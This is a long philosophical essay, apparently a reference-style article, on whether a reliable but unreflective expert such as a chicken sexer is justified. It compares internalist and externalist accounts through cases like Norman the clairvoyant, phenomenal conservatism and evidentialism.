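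Nour is also further from a real expert than she first seems. Srinivasan specifies that Nour's mind registers the tone of her host's voice and the fleeting expressions on his face without her consciously hearing or seeing them, which makes her a blank expert. Psychologists disagree about how much people can perceive unconsciously. Srinivasan replies that if nobody could do what Nour does, her case would be no worse than Norman's, since his power is impossible too. That reply keeps the two cases alike, but it means Nour may be less realistic than she was meant to be.

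Srinivasan also considers a version of Nour who consciously experiences the cues. Another woman could have exactly the same experiences with a host who is merely awkward. Srinivasan thinks this woman's belief isn't justified, so Nour's experiences can't be what justifies hers. An internalist is unlikely to agree, since the two dinner guests are alike in the same way as Norma and Vicki.

### Is only the expert justified?

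A reliabilist who wants to defend the expert without defending Norman needs a difference between them. The simplest is that Norman has a defeater. BonJour says Norman has no evidence against his power, but Schwarz finds this hard to imagine. Norman presumably knows that he has learned almost everything about his surroundings through his senses, which is strong evidence that he can't find out where the President is without them. He would need unusual evidence that he can for the question to be open. When Schwarz imagines Norman with such evidence, he no longer feels that Norman's belief is unjustified.

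The expert has no such problem. People can recognize friends' faces without being able to say how, so she needn't be surprised that she can recognize male chicks. If Norman's only fault is that he ignores what he knows about clairvoyance, reliabilists can treat him and the expert differently by adding a condition about defeaters, as Goldman does. But knowing that people have abilities they can't explain also gives the expert some reason to trust her own, so an internalist can use this knowledge to distinguish the two cases too.

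Harmen Ghijsen explains the defeater by how the mind works. He thinks we have largely unconscious systems for checking new information, which reject it if it comes from an untrustworthy source or conflicts with what we already believe. Norman's and Truetemp's systems should have rejected their strange thoughts, so their beliefs are unjustified. Nothing about a chicken sexer's impression that a chick is male would lead a working system to reject it.

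Egeland replies with a case about Norbert Jr., who lives in a world where most people become clairvoyant soon after puberty. Clairvoyance has helped their ancestors survive for hundreds of years, and their checking systems have evolved to let clairvoyant beliefs through. Norbert Jr.'s family and friends have never told him about this. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. His checking system is working properly, but Egeland thinks he is no more justified than Norman.

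The case is a problem for Ghijsen if we share that reaction, but it is harder to judge than Egeland suggests. We have to imagine that Norbert Jr. has grown up among clairvoyants without ever noticing that people know about distant events. We may also be picturing someone like ourselves, who would find such a belief bizarre, when for Norbert Jr. it might be as natural as a sudden fear of snakes is for us.

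Other externalists consider how the person came to be accurate. On Kelp's account, the chicken sexer's training gives her a genuine ability. Truetemp has none, because the surgeon gave him his accuracy all at once. Norman may not have one either, since BonJour doesn't say where his power came from.

To see whether training makes the difference, we can swap the histories. Suppose Norman took a course in clairvoyance as a child, and his teachers corrected him until he was nearly always right, but he has since forgotten the course. Suppose also that a blow to the head gives a woman with no training the chicken sexer's ability, so that male and female chicks now look different to her. If training were what mattered, this Norman would be justified and the woman wouldn't be. I suspect many people would find her belief at least as reasonable as his, because she can see a difference and he has only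 a hunch. That suggests our reaction depends more on what the person experiences than on how they got the ability.

Daniel Breyer and John Greco propose that Norman's and Truetemp's faculties aren't properly integrated with the rest of their minds. Truetemp, for example, never checks a thermometer. The proposal fits real experts well, since the chicken sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed knew when to doubt themselves and showed difficult birds to colleagues.

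But an ability usually becomes integrated when a person relies on it and finds out how well it works. If Truetemp starts choosing his clothes by his temperature thoughts, he will soon learn that he is comfortable when he trusts them and cold when he doesn't. His faculty is now better integrated, but he also has evidence that it works. An internalist can say that the evidence, rather than the integration, justifies his beliefs. To show that integration matters in itself, an externalist would need someone whose faculty was fully integrated but who had learned nothing about its accuracy.

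Defeaters, training and integration all help explain why the expert seems better off than Norman. But in realistic cases they also tend to give her more evidence. Once we take that evidence away, as in the case of the blank expert, it is much less clear that she is better off.

### Could the expert know without being justified?

An internalist who finds it obvious that the chicken sexer knows the chick is male can still deny that she is justified. Richard Foley suggests this about his untested trainee. According to *Why Justification Matters* (Smithies 2015), Foley holds that a person's belief is rational if it is immune to criticism by her own deepest standards. A trainee who reflected on his standards might well criticize himself for trusting an untested knack. The knack would be just as accurate, so he could have knowledge without this kind of rationality.

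Freedman (2010), in *The Limits of Internalism*, also argues that people can have knowledge without justification in the internalist sense. On this view, someone knows something if her belief is true and not true by accident. She can meet the second condition by having good reasons or by forming the belief reliably. Freedman agrees that the informed expert is no problem for internalists. The hard case is someone who is "superblind" (Robert Brandom's term), who knows neither how her reliable process works nor that she is using one.

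Brandom thinks that such people can have knowledge but that they are rare. Freedman, a survivor of rape, argues that they are common among survivors of sexual violence. Many people assume that the world is basically fair and that careful people can keep themselves safe. An attack may destroy these assumptions and leave the survivor with a truer view of how common such violence is. One survey found that 17.6% of women in the United States had survived a rape or attempted rape. But trauma may also leave her unable to recall the attack, so she can't give it as a reason for what she now believes.

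This is a more important example than chicken sexing, and it doesn't depend on an invented power. But a survivor who has forgotten the details may still remember that someone attacked her, which is a reason to think careful people aren't always safe. The example works only if she can't recall the attack at all and has no other evidence, such as what she has read or heard from friends. It is also hard to show that her new beliefs come from a reliable process. The statistics show that some of them are true, but Freedman acknowledges that survivors can also form false beliefs, such as that all men are predators.

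Smithies gives a fuller account of what the expert might lack. It draws on William Alston's suggestion that we have a concept of justification because we challenge one another's beliefs and try to defend them. On this view, a justified belief is one that could survive this kind of critical reflection. Smithies adds that the reflection must be ideal, since people who reflect badly may give up good beliefs or keep bad ones. The ideal thinker has only the believer's evidence, but she reflects on it perfectly.

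The argument for access internalism then goes as follows:

1. You have justification to believe something if and only if you have some basis on which you would believe it after ideal critical reflection.
2. You have such a basis if and only if reflection alone gives you justification to believe that you have justification for the belief.
3. So you have justification to believe something if and only if reflection alone gives you justification to believe that you do.

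The second step depends on the purpose of critical reflection, which is to bring your beliefs into line with your justified views about what you should believe. Smithies admits that this account uses justification to explain justification. It therefore can't explain what justification is in other terms, but we can still learn something from it about how justification is structured.

Norman fails the test because, however well he reflected, he would find no reason to think he had justification for his belief about the President. A young child who can't reflect at all can pass, because the question is what an ideal thinker would make of the child's evidence. An informed expert passes easily. A naive expert passes if an ideal thinker would accept the way the chick looks as a good reason, while a blank expert seems to fail.

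Michael Bergmann argues that access internalists face a dilemma. If a believer must see her grounds as supporting her belief, she needs a further justified belief about that support, then another about the support for that belief, and so on without end. If she only has to be aware of her grounds, she might not see that they are relevant. Her belief could then be as accidental from her point of view as Norman's is from his.

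Smithies and Egeland both reply that the believer needs only justification for these further beliefs and doesn't have to hold them. The series is still endless, but it is harmless because nobody has to form the beliefs in it. Egeland gives the example of someone who believes that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland because a trustworthy person told her, but who can't at the moment recall being told. The truth of her belief isn't an accident from her point of view, since she has justification to believe that she has the memory and that it supports her belief.

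This avoids the regress, but it stretches the idea of a point of view. If a memory she can't recall is part of her perspective, an externalist may ask why the cue the blank expert has unconsciously registered isn't part of hers. An internalist has to explain why introspection gives someone justification to believe that she has the memory, but not that she has registered the cue.

Smithies can't separate knowledge from justification as Foley does, because he regards justification as necessary for knowledge. An internalist who does separate them has to accept some awkward results. Suppose the expert knows that a chick is male but has no justification for believing it. If she realizes this, she should apparently be able to say, "It's male, but I have no justification for believing that it is." Smithies thinks it is irrational to believe something of this form, yet on Foley's separation both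 halves are true and she may know both.

If her belief is unjustified, it also seems that she should give it up, which is strange because she would lose knowledge by doing so.

If the expert can know without being justified, the original problem returns, because the internalist needs a reason to deny that Norman and Truetemp can too. Lehrer's complaint was that Truetemp doesn't *know* the temperature, and Truetemp's belief is as reliable as the expert's. An internalist who says that only the expert knows must find some other difference between them, and she will have the same difficulties with training and integration as the reliabilists did. She could instead say that all three know, but most people in the surveys denied that Truetemp does.

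### Are internalists and externalists just using "justified" differently?

Alston came to think that philosophers were using the word "justified" for several good qualities that a belief can have. Norman's belief has one of them, since he formed it reliably, but lacks another, since he has no accessible grounds for it. Alston saw little point in then asking whether the belief is really justified. He proposed that epistemologists drop the word and study the qualities separately.

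Smithies agrees that beliefs can be good in several ways but wants to keep the word "justification". The proposal is to choose an important role for the concept and ask what justification must be like to fill it. For Smithies, that role concerns critical reflection. Access internalists claim only that one important quality of beliefs is accessible. Someone who accepts that there is such a quality, but uses "justification" for reliability, disagrees with them only about a word. To disagree about more than the word, she must argue that no important quality is accessible in this way.

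This makes access internalism easier to defend but less ambitious, and many reliabilists could accept it. Srinivasan notes that Goldman has a notion of "weak" justification and that Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, another externalist, speaks of "reasonableness". Both are close to what internalists have in mind. Srinivasan thinks a real disagreement remains, because these externalists say that the kind of justification needed for *knowledge* doesn't depend only on the believer's mind. To remove that disagreement, we would have to say that there are several kinds of knowledge as well.

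Schwarz is willing to say something like this. On this view, "knowledge" means different things in different contexts, and sometimes means no more than true belief, so we can't tell which kind of justification we are discussing by asking what knowledge requires. Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge also allows more than one answer about the expert.

But even if there are several kinds of justification, some questions about the expert aren't merely verbal. A hatchery owner deciding whether to hire her needs to know how often she is right, and it doesn't matter whether she knows this herself. When the expert picks up a chick, she has to decide whether to trust her impression, and she can't do that by appealing to a reliability she knows nothing about. If the chick's looking male gives her a good reason to believe that it is male, she has something to go on that Norman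 lacks, whatever we call it.

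## Is the way things look to the expert enough to justify her?

A naive expert has no record of her successes, but the chick in her hand looks male to her. Many internalists think this is enough to justify her belief that it is male. When she reflects, she can't find the cue that guides her, but she can tell that the chick looks male to her. If these internalists are right, the second premise of the objection is false, because something she can find by reflection does justify her belief.

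Internalists call a state of this kind a seeming. Seemings are meant to solve a problem that Hauptfeld describes. When an expert and a novice look at the same thing, it can appear that they have the same conscious experience but only the expert is justified. One solution is that a seeming comes between the sensory experience and the judgment. Both people see a small convex bead, but the chick seems male only to the expert. Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, makes a similar point with drawings that seem to show a duck one moment and a rabbit the next, while the visual state causing both seemings stays the same.

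### Phenomenal conservatism

The best-known theory of how seemings justify beliefs is Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, Huemer (2006) holds that if it seems to someone that P, and she has no defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing P.

"Seems" covers perception, memory, introspection and intuition. A seeming isn't a belief, since a stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Nor is it just an inclination to believe, since people can be inclined to believe something merely because they want it to be true, as Huemer points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. "Thereby" means that the seeming is enough, so the expert doesn't have to show first that her impressions are accurate. But a faint impression gives her only a little justification,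 and she loses her justification if she learns, say, that the lamp in the shed distorts the shape of the bead.

Huemer argues for the principle with a story about Susan, a brain in a vat who is also clairvoyant. Her senses are completely unreliable and her clairvoyance is highly reliable, but the two seem equally trustworthy to her and she has no reason to doubt either. One day she seems to see a dog that isn't there, and she also has a clairvoyant experience of a real purple unicorn grazing in a field.

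According to reliabilism, Susan is justified in believing in the unicorn but not in the dog. Suppose she does believe in the unicorn but not in the dog, and she describes her state of mind accurately. She would have to say that the two experiences seem alike in every way that matters, but that she accepts one and not the other "for no apparent reason". Huemer calls this the Absurd Speech, because nobody in a rational state of mind could truthfully make it. He concludes that if two things seem the same to someone in every respect that bears on what to believe, she can't be justified in believing one but not the other.

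Huemer also argues against mentalists who think a mental state can affect justification without affecting how things seem. Suppose Sam feels resentment but mistakes it for indignation. The next day he does feel indignation, but he can't tell the two feelings apart. His mental state has changed, yet he is no more justified in believing that he feels indignant than he was before. Huemer concludes that justification must depend on how things appear, and he thinks the most natural explanation is that someone is justified in believing P because it appears to her that P.

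The argument shows that Susan shouldn't treat the dog and the unicorn differently, but it is less clear that she should believe in both. She could also avoid the Absurd Speech by believing in neither until she had evidence that her experiences were accurate. Huemer replies that this would lead to scepticism. If every source of belief needs independent evidence of its reliability, then so does the source of that evidence, and so on without end.

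On Huemer's principle, an informed expert has two kinds of support, how the chick looks to her and her track record. A naive expert has only the look, but if she bases her belief on it and has no defeaters, her belief has some justification. Norman's belief has no justification if it simply pops into his head. If he had a vivid vision of the President in New York, his belief would have some justification, though Huemer thinks that what ordinary people know about the world would largely defeat that justification.

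The principle doesn't connect the strength of her justification with her skill. A mediocre sexer would be just as justified if chicks seemed as clearly male to him and he didn't know he was mediocre. If Kahneman and Klein are right that no inner sign separates good intuitions from bad ones, there may be many people like him.

### Does training change what an expert sees?

The internalist reply assumes that the chick looks different to the expert than to a novice. Elijah Chudnoff, a philosopher who studies expertise, argues in *Forming Impressions* (2020) that training has this effect. On his account, when an expert birdwatcher sees an American robin, her visual experience represents it as an American robin. To a novice, it looks like a bird with an orange breast and grey underparts.

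The expert can point out the black head and the white ring round the eye, and the novice will then agree that it is a robin. But Chudnoff thinks this changes only the novice's judgment, not how the bird looks to him. On this account, the parts of the mind that produce visual experience work largely on their own and take a long time to retrain.

Intuition is different. Novices in physics think two problems are alike because both involve pulleys, while experts see that solving them takes different principles. If an expert explains why, the problems may come to seem different to the novice too. The expert can do this because intuitions come from general thinking, which she can take the novice through.

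Chudnoff's account suggests that the novices in the chick-sexing experiment, who improved after reading a sheet about the bead, probably saw a convex bead, remembered the sheet and worked out that the chick was male. They probably didn't come to see the chick as male. If so, two people can sort chicks equally well even though male chicks look male to only one of them, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether someone has the seeming that internalists rely on.

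*Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise* (Chudnoff 2019) separates expertise in forming impressions from expertise in performing actions. A radiologist who can tell that an X-ray is abnormal without scanning its details has the first kind, as does a chess master to whom good moves immediately occur. A fast typist has the second kind, as does someone who can multiply large numbers in her head. The chick sexer has the first kind. Her skill lies partly in how things strike her, so she has an impression to find when she reflects.

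In *Expert Knowledge by Perception*, Ransom agrees that learning can enrich experts' perceptual experience, but points out that this doesn't settle how their beliefs are justified. If an expert's background knowledge makes a robin look like a robin to her, her belief may depend on that knowledge and not just on how the bird looks.

### The two prospectors

Peter Markie's main objection to phenomenal conservatism is based on an example of two people panning for gold who both look at the same gold nugget. One has learned to identify gold on sight, and the nugget looks like gold to her. The other has no such skill, but he wants so much to find gold that it looks like gold to him too. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both have some justification for believing it is gold. Markie thinks wishful thinking shouldn't put the novice in as good a position as the expert.

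The example is less convincing if the novice merely feels inclined to believe that he has struck gold, because Huemer doesn't count that as a seeming. But desires and beliefs might sometimes change how things look. In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this makes his face look angry to her. If she then takes his expression as evidence of his anger, an unjustified belief has helped to justify itself. The novice's case is a problem if his wish to find gold changes how things look to him in the same way.

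Huemer accepts that the novice is justified, and in *Evidence Is Seemings* he compares such cases to a false diary entry. Suppose you once wrote in your diary that you had stroked a black cat, because irrational thinking had led you to mistake a dog for one. Ten years later, you have forgotten the incident and you read the entry. You can reasonably believe that you stroked a cat, because your evidence now supports this, however badly you were thinking when you created it.

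Defenders of this answer must still explain why the novice seems worse off. Matthew Skene suggests that in such cases we confuse the belief, which is rational, with the person, who isn't. Chris Tucker suggests that the person has justification but is blameworthy and lacks something else that knowledge requires. These answers let the naive expert count as justified by making justification quite easy to get. Her skill explains why the chick looks male to her and why she is right, but it makes her no more justified than someone misled by wishful thinking. A reliabilist will object that the theory leaves out what we admire about her.

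Another answer is to exclude seemings that come from wishes, fears or unjustified beliefs. But the novice may be unable to tell that his wish made the pebble look like gold, just as the naive expert can't tell that her training made the chick look male. They would then differ in justification because of something neither could discover by reflection. Access internalists can't accept this, but mentalists can, since wishes and skills are part of the mind.

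An access internalist could instead appeal to what the experience is like. Toivonen's 2023 review of Chudnoff's book, *The experience, representational content, and epistemology of perceptual and intellectual impressions*, reports that Chudnoff ties justification to "presentational phenomenology". Roughly, an experience has this quality when it seems to show you what makes your belief true, as when you clearly see a dog on the path ahead. A prospector with only a hopeful hunch has no such experience, but he may have one if his wish makes the pebble look brighter and yellower than it is.

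In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, Smithies takes the stricter view that only perceptual experiences and perceptual memories have the "presentational force" that lets them justify beliefs without needing justification themselves. The chess master's sense that a move is good would not qualify. A chick sexer's impression would qualify only if she literally sees the chick as male, as Chudnoff's account suggests. If she just sees a bead and then feels sure, her impression would not qualify either.

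Huemer has a general argument against people who deny that seemings justify beliefs. Their denial presumably rests on how things seem to them, so by their own standards it isn't justified. BonJour replies that these critics need only accept that some seemings justify beliefs. His reply is compatible with the restrictions but gives no reason to prefer one restriction to another.

### Does the best explanation matter?

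McCain and Moretti, in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, give a different reason for thinking that the look alone isn't enough. Suppose someone asks the naive expert why she thinks the chick is male, and she answers that it looks male to her. She is now thinking about her own impression as well as the chick. McCain and Moretti argue that once a person is aware of an impression as an impression, which might be wrong, she no longer feels that she is faced with the facts. On their view, the impression then no longer justifies her belief by itself, and she needs a reason to trust it.

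If they are right, the look stops justifying the expert's belief just when an access internalist asks her to find it. As a description of experience, this seems too strong. You can notice that you are having a visual experience of a cup without the cup seeming any less real. But an expert who thinks about her impression may well wonder whether it is accurate, and she can't settle that from the impression alone.

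According to McCain and Moretti's phenomenal explanationism, when it seems to someone that P, this gives her some justification for believing P if and only if, given all her evidence, the truth of P is an essential part of the best potential explanation of why it seems so. The best explanation is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true.

This could distinguish the two prospectors. The novice knows he has never learned to recognize gold and that he badly wants to find some, so his wish may explain why the pebble looks like gold to him at least as well as its being gold does. The skilled prospector knows she has learned to recognize gold, so the best explanation of why it looks like gold to her is that it is gold.

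The naive sexer's case is harder to judge because she may remember no training. But chicks have always looked to her like one of two kinds, and she knows that people can often recognize things without being able to say how. The best explanation of how a chick looks to her may well be that she is responding to its sex. However, a beginner with the same memories and equally steady impressions would also be justified, even if his impressions were no guide to a chick's sex.

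The theory also doesn't support access internalism. McCain and Moretti say the believer need not be able to tell that P belongs to the best explanation, and they regard their view as a form of mentalism. An access internalist would have to add that the expert could work this out by reflection. A thoughtful chick sexer perhaps could, but a small child who recognizes a dog could not.

### The speckled hen

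Philosophers use the example of a speckled hen to ask when an experience justifies a belief that matches it. If you glance at a hen with three speckles, you are justified in believing that it has three. If you glance at a hen with 48 speckles and guess that it has 48, your belief isn't justified, even if all 48 are in plain view. So a belief isn't justified just because it matches the experience.

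A phenomenal conservative can say that the second hen seems to you to have a lot of speckles, but doesn't seem to have 48. Similarly, a novice sees the convex bead, but the chick doesn't seem male to him. The cue is part of his experience, but it doesn't yet give him a reason to believe anything about the chick's sex.

Sosa has a different explanation, which Roark discusses in *Epistemic Justification without Virtue*. Sosa holds that a justified belief must be safe, meaning that you couldn't easily have held it and been wrong. A guess normally isn't safe. But if some law of nature gave every hen 48 speckles, a guess of 48 would be safe and still not justified. So Sosa also requires the belief to come from an intellectual virtue, and guessing isn't one.

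Roark then imagines Jeremy, who wakes up on his thirtieth birthday able to see at a glance that a hen has 48 speckles. He is as confident and reliable about this as he has always been about three speckles. Roark thinks Jeremy is justified, since he now does with 48 speckles just what he used to do with three. In a second version, the ability comes and goes, but Jeremy can tell when he has it because the number is then clear to him. Roark thinks Jeremy is justified at those times too, and uses the case to question whether justification requires a virtue.

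Phenomenal conservatives can agree with Roark about Jeremy, but they have to say the same about people without his ability. Suppose his sister Joan also wakes up to find that hens seem to have exact numbers of speckles, but her numbers are usually wrong. One hen seems to her to have 48 speckles, just as clearly. If clear seemings are enough, she is as justified as he is. A reliabilist can say that only Jeremy is justified.

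In practice, Jeremy and Joan would not stay alike for long. Both know that people can't normally count 48 speckles at a glance, which gives them a reason to doubt what they see. If they counted the speckles on a few hens, Jeremy would become an informed expert and Joan would stop trusting her impressions. The theories disagree clearly only if we suppose neither knows anything about what people can normally see.

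Huemer makes a similar point about another of Markie's examples, in which a brain malfunction makes it seem to someone that a walnut tree was planted on 24 April 1914. Anyone with ordinary knowledge would have a reason to doubt this impression. Huemer thinks we can hardly imagine the case if the person lacks that knowledge, so we shouldn't trust our reaction to it much. The naive chick sexer is easier to imagine, since most of us can tell men from women without being able to list all the features we use.

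### Are there any seemings before belief?

Timothy Williamson doubts the existence of the seemings that internalists appeal to, at least as Boghossian describes them. For Boghossian, a seeming presents something as true but is not a belief or even a disposition to believe. It has to be separate from the belief it justifies, because otherwise the belief would be justifying itself. It also has to be consciously accessible, because it is the believer's reason.

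Williamson, in *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, looks for impressions on which he bases his perceptual beliefs and can't find them. When it visually appears to him that a car is coming, his sight disposes him to believe that a car is coming, without any earlier impression that he is aware of. He also thinks a mind that worked in Boghossian's way would be dangerously slow, because conscious processing takes time. A creature that had to consult its impressions before forming a belief about what it saw would probably be too slow to escape predators. Chick sexers, who have half a second for each bird, are a good example of the speed he has in mind.

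Boghossian argues that without seemings, our perceptual beliefs would feel like guesses. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (Boghossian 2020), he contrasts our ordinary judgments with Norman's belief about the President, which simply pops into Norman's head. Boghossian thinks ours differ because something first seems true to us. He adds that some conscious states are easy to overlook unless you know what to look for. For example, when you try to attend to your sensation of blue, you tend to notice only the blue.

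Williamson replies that seeing a car doesn't feel like guessing because it feels like knowing. If someone asks why you believe a picture is crooked, you may properly answer, "I can see that it's crooked." Saying only that it looks crooked often sounds like backing down. Williamson also warns that people who are asked to justify themselves may invent an answer. An expert who says "It just looks male" may therefore be trying to satisfy the questioner rather than reporting what her belief rests on.

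Much of the dispute is about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Boghossian says that once you know the lines are equal, you lose the inclination to believe otherwise, but they still look unequal. If so, their looking unequal can't be an inclination to believe that they are. Williamson answers that you may still have the inclination but resist it, and cites evidence that various cues can weaken the illusion.

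Boghossian also points out that pigeons, parrots and insects are subject to the illusion, though we should hesitate to say they are disposed to believe things. Williamson replies with Alex, a grey parrot who could say which of two coloured lines was bigger with about 80% accuracy. It would be strange to deny that Alex had beliefs about the lines. More generally, researchers conclude that animals experience the illusion when the animals act as if one line were longer, which is also how we would expect them to act if they believed it.

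Williamson's complaint about speed is not decisive. An experience could be someone's reason even if she doesn't first notice it and then draw a conclusion from it. When you pull your hand off a hot stove, the pain may be your reason although you never consider it. Boghossian could say that the look of a chick is the expert's reason in the same way, and that it is accessible because she could attend to it if she tried.

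Chick sexing itself also provides some evidence that how a bird looks to the expert is distinct from what she believes about it. Sexers sometimes set aside a doubtful bird for a colleague, so a chick can presumably look male to them before they are ready to believe it is. Williamson could call this a resisted inclination to believe. But the sexer's inclination would distinguish her from Norman only if it came with something his lacked.

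The feeling of knowing won't help an access internalist much. It comes with the belief, so it can't easily be the reason for it, and Williamson accepts that people can have the same feeling when they are mistaken. On his view, we should first ask whether the expert knows that the chick is male. If she sees that it is, she knows, whether or not she also has a separate impression. If he is right, she may be very well placed to get the truth, but that doesn't depend on the state the internalist appeals to here.

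### Moral impressions

Boghossian extends the theory to morality. On this view, an intellectual seeming, the impression that something is obviously true, justifies most people in believing that it is wrong to hurt someone just for fun. The same would apply to the ordinary moral believers in Star's examples.

Williamson objects that, on this theory, bigots' beliefs would be justified too. His example is a consistent Nazi. It seems obviously true to the Nazi that he should kill people he regards as non-Aryan, and none of his other beliefs or intuitions count against this. Boghossian doubts that any real Nazi would be so consistent, but accepts that a false intuition can give some justification for a false moral belief. Williamson describes this as a kind of "prejudice-laundering", in which an unconscious prejudice produces an intuition that then justifies the prejudice.

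Williamson adds that if the Nazi is justified in believing he should kill, it is hard to see why he wouldn't be justified in killing. Boghossian replies that our perspective may affect what we are justified in believing in a way that it doesn't affect what we have reason to do. Williamson sees no good reason to treat belief and action so differently, because the internalist idea that it is unfair to judge people by what they can't tell applies just as much to their actions.

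The Nazi's case is like that of Markie's novice, but with much more at stake. In both cases, an influence that the person can't detect makes something seem true. To be consistent, an internalist who accepts that the prospector is justified should also accept that the Nazi's belief has some justification. An internalist can avoid this result by counting only perceptual seemings, but then Star's ordinary moral believers can't rely on their impressions either.

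### The expert to whom nothing seems different

None of these replies applies straightforwardly to a blank expert, because no chick looks male to her. The real people most like her are those with blindsight. As Smithies explains in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, damage to the visual cortex leaves them with large blind spots. Many report seeing nothing in these areas, but their guesses about what is there can be reliable.

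Tucker thinks blindsighted people have weak seemings, which are feelings that a particular answer is true. If so, a blank expert might have a similar feeling that the chick is male, and so a little justification. But Norman could have the same kind of feeling about the President, so he might have a little justification too, which an internalist who wants to defend only the expert would not want to accept.

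Smithies denies that such feelings are enough. A judgment also represents something as true, but it can't justify itself, and a hunch can't justify a belief either. Only an experience that seems to present the facts can provide that justification, and neither blindsight nor the blank expert's skill provides such an experience. On this view her belief isn't justified, so the first premise of the objection is false in her case.

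Some philosophers would also question whether she has learned to perceive anything new. Psychologists often define perceptual learning by improved performance, and she would meet that definition. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning*, Kevin Connolly and Adrienne Prettyman have argued that it must also change what perception is like for the person. By their standard, whatever she has learned isn't a new way of perceiving chicks.

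An internalist who relies on seemings can therefore say that the naive expert is justified and the blank expert is not. The verdict on the blank expert is easier to accept because the studies of real experts found nobody quite like her. An internalist who still thinks she is justified needs to find support in something that isn't reflected in how the chick seems to her, such as what her training has left in her mind.

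## Can the expert's training count as evidence she has?

A chick sexer's training may have left something in her mind that supports her judgment, even if she can't put it into words. Feldman and Conee, as mentalists, do not require a believer to be able to state her reasons. By their standards, a theory that required people to state their reasons or persuade others wouldn't be internalist.

Feldman and Conee prefer a form of mentalism called evidentialism. In *Evidentialism* (1985), they define it as the view that a person is justified in believing something if and only if believing it fits the evidence she has at the time. For them, the question is whether the expert's training gave her evidence that she still has.

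### The woodpecker and the logic problem

Feldman and Conee argue for internalism using pairs of cases, two of which involve experts. In one, an expert birdwatcher and a novice get a good look at the same bird, and it looks exactly the same to both. The expert immediately knows that it is a woodpecker, but the novice has no good reason to think so and isn't justified in believing it.

In the other example, a teaching assistant and a beginning student look at a logic problem. Both know that one sentence is true, and they must decide whether certain others are true as well. The student has no idea which ones follow, but the teaching assistant can simply see that some do, so she is justified in believing them.

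Feldman and Conee argue that the bird and the view of it can't explain why only the expert is justified, because they are the same for both birdwatchers. But the expert knows what woodpeckers look like, and the novice would be equally justified if he learned this too. Likewise, the sentences stand in the same logical relations whoever reads them, but only the teaching assistant grasps those relations. Feldman and Conee conclude that the best explanation in each case is a difference between the two people's minds.

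These pairs, along with Bob and Ray and two other examples, are meant to support internalism without proving it. As with Bob and Ray, a reliabilist can also explain the difference, because learning what woodpeckers look like makes a person better at recognizing them.

The birdwatcher isn't a virtuoso expert, since Feldman and Conee describe her as having reasonable beliefs about how woodpeckers look. Alston's *An Internalist Externalism* (1988) describes a closer case. Two people have the same visual experience of a dog, and both believe that it is a collie. One is responding to features distinctive of collies, while the other would take any largish dog for a collie. Only the first person's belief seems justified.

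Alston says the two beliefs have different grounds, because a belief's ground includes only those features of the experience that actually guided it. A mentalist can accept this if being guided by a feature is a fact about the mind. Alston's answer helps an access internalist less, since perhaps neither person can tell which features guided him. Alston notes that we often recognize people by subtle cues we can't specify even after careful reflection.

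### What might training leave in her mind?

A trained chick sexer might have beliefs about how male chicks look, a memory of usually being right, and a disposition to judge a chick male when its bead is round.

| | Is it mental? | Can she find it by reflection? | Is it evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored beliefs about how males look | Yes | Usually, though perhaps only with a chick in front of her | Yes, if she is justified in holding them |
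| A remembered record of success | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the kind of judgment it covers |
| A trained disposition she can't state | Probably | No, though she can notice the judgments it produces | Disputed |

Her beliefs about how males look needn't mention particular features. Feldman and Conee suggest the birdwatcher may believe that any bird that looks *like that* is a woodpecker. A sexer holding a chick could have a similar belief without being able to describe the bead. Even a naive expert could have such a belief, but a blank expert couldn't, because males don't look any particular way to her.

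This belief also needs justification, which may come from what her teachers told her. Feldman and Conee point out that adults teach children to identify what they see. When a child seems to see a book, part of her evidence that it is a book is that people she trusts have called such things books. Similarly, an instructor who says "male" or "female" over each bird gives a trainee evidence about how males look, even if she never learns how accurate she has become. Norman the clairvoyant has had no such teaching.

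Feldman and Conee describe one form of a record of success in their reply to Alvin Plantinga, a critic of internalism. Plantinga argued that the only evidence an internalist can offer for simple sums such as 2 + 1 = 3 is that we feel drawn to believe them. He thought that every belief attracts its holder in this way, so on the internalist's view every belief would be justified. Feldman and Conee reply that we hold some beliefs reluctantly or out of fear, and that we have other evidence about sums. We have been doing them since childhood, and if we had been getting them wrong, we would probably have run into trouble and someone would have corrected us.

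An expert who has never seen her results might have evidence of this kind. Suppose she knows that farmers have bought hens on her word for years and none has complained. If farmers would notice a batch full of cockerels, their silence is good evidence that she is accurate. The workers in Star's factory can't reason this way, because they would never hear about their mistakes.

The trained disposition is the hardest of the three to classify. Feldman and Conee mention a form of internalism on which the teaching assistant differs from the student in skill, not evidence. On that view, an expert's training could justify her beliefs without giving her any evidence. But a reliable response to one's surroundings need not be mental. Pupils narrow in bright light, and nobody thinks this reflex justifies a belief that the light is bright. A mentalist therefore needs to explain why the disposition to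 call certain chicks male is mental when the reflex isn't.

### Stored evidence and the sleeping passenger

At any moment people are conscious of very little of what they know. To explain how the rest can be justified, Feldman suggested that a person's evidence needn't be conscious at the time. Goldman took this to mean that a disposition to have conscious evidence can justify a belief, and objected with the example of a train passenger who has woken from a nap but hasn't opened his eyes. The passenger could get excellent evidence about the landscape just by opening them, but he isn't yet justified in believing anything about its details.

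Feldman and Conee answer that the passenger has only the potential to acquire evidence. If he remembered seeing a lake before he fell asleep, that memory would be stored evidence, because it would already be in his mind even while he was thinking about something else.

Feldman and Conee offer two accounts of how stored evidence can justify beliefs. On the first, only conscious evidence justifies a belief in the fullest sense, and stored memories provide a secondary, dispositional kind of justification. This account implies that very few of anyone's beliefs are fully justified at any given time. On the second, stored memories can justify beliefs just as conscious evidence does. Feldman and Conee don't choose between these accounts, but they add that stored evidence is usually accessible, so access internalists can appeal to it too.

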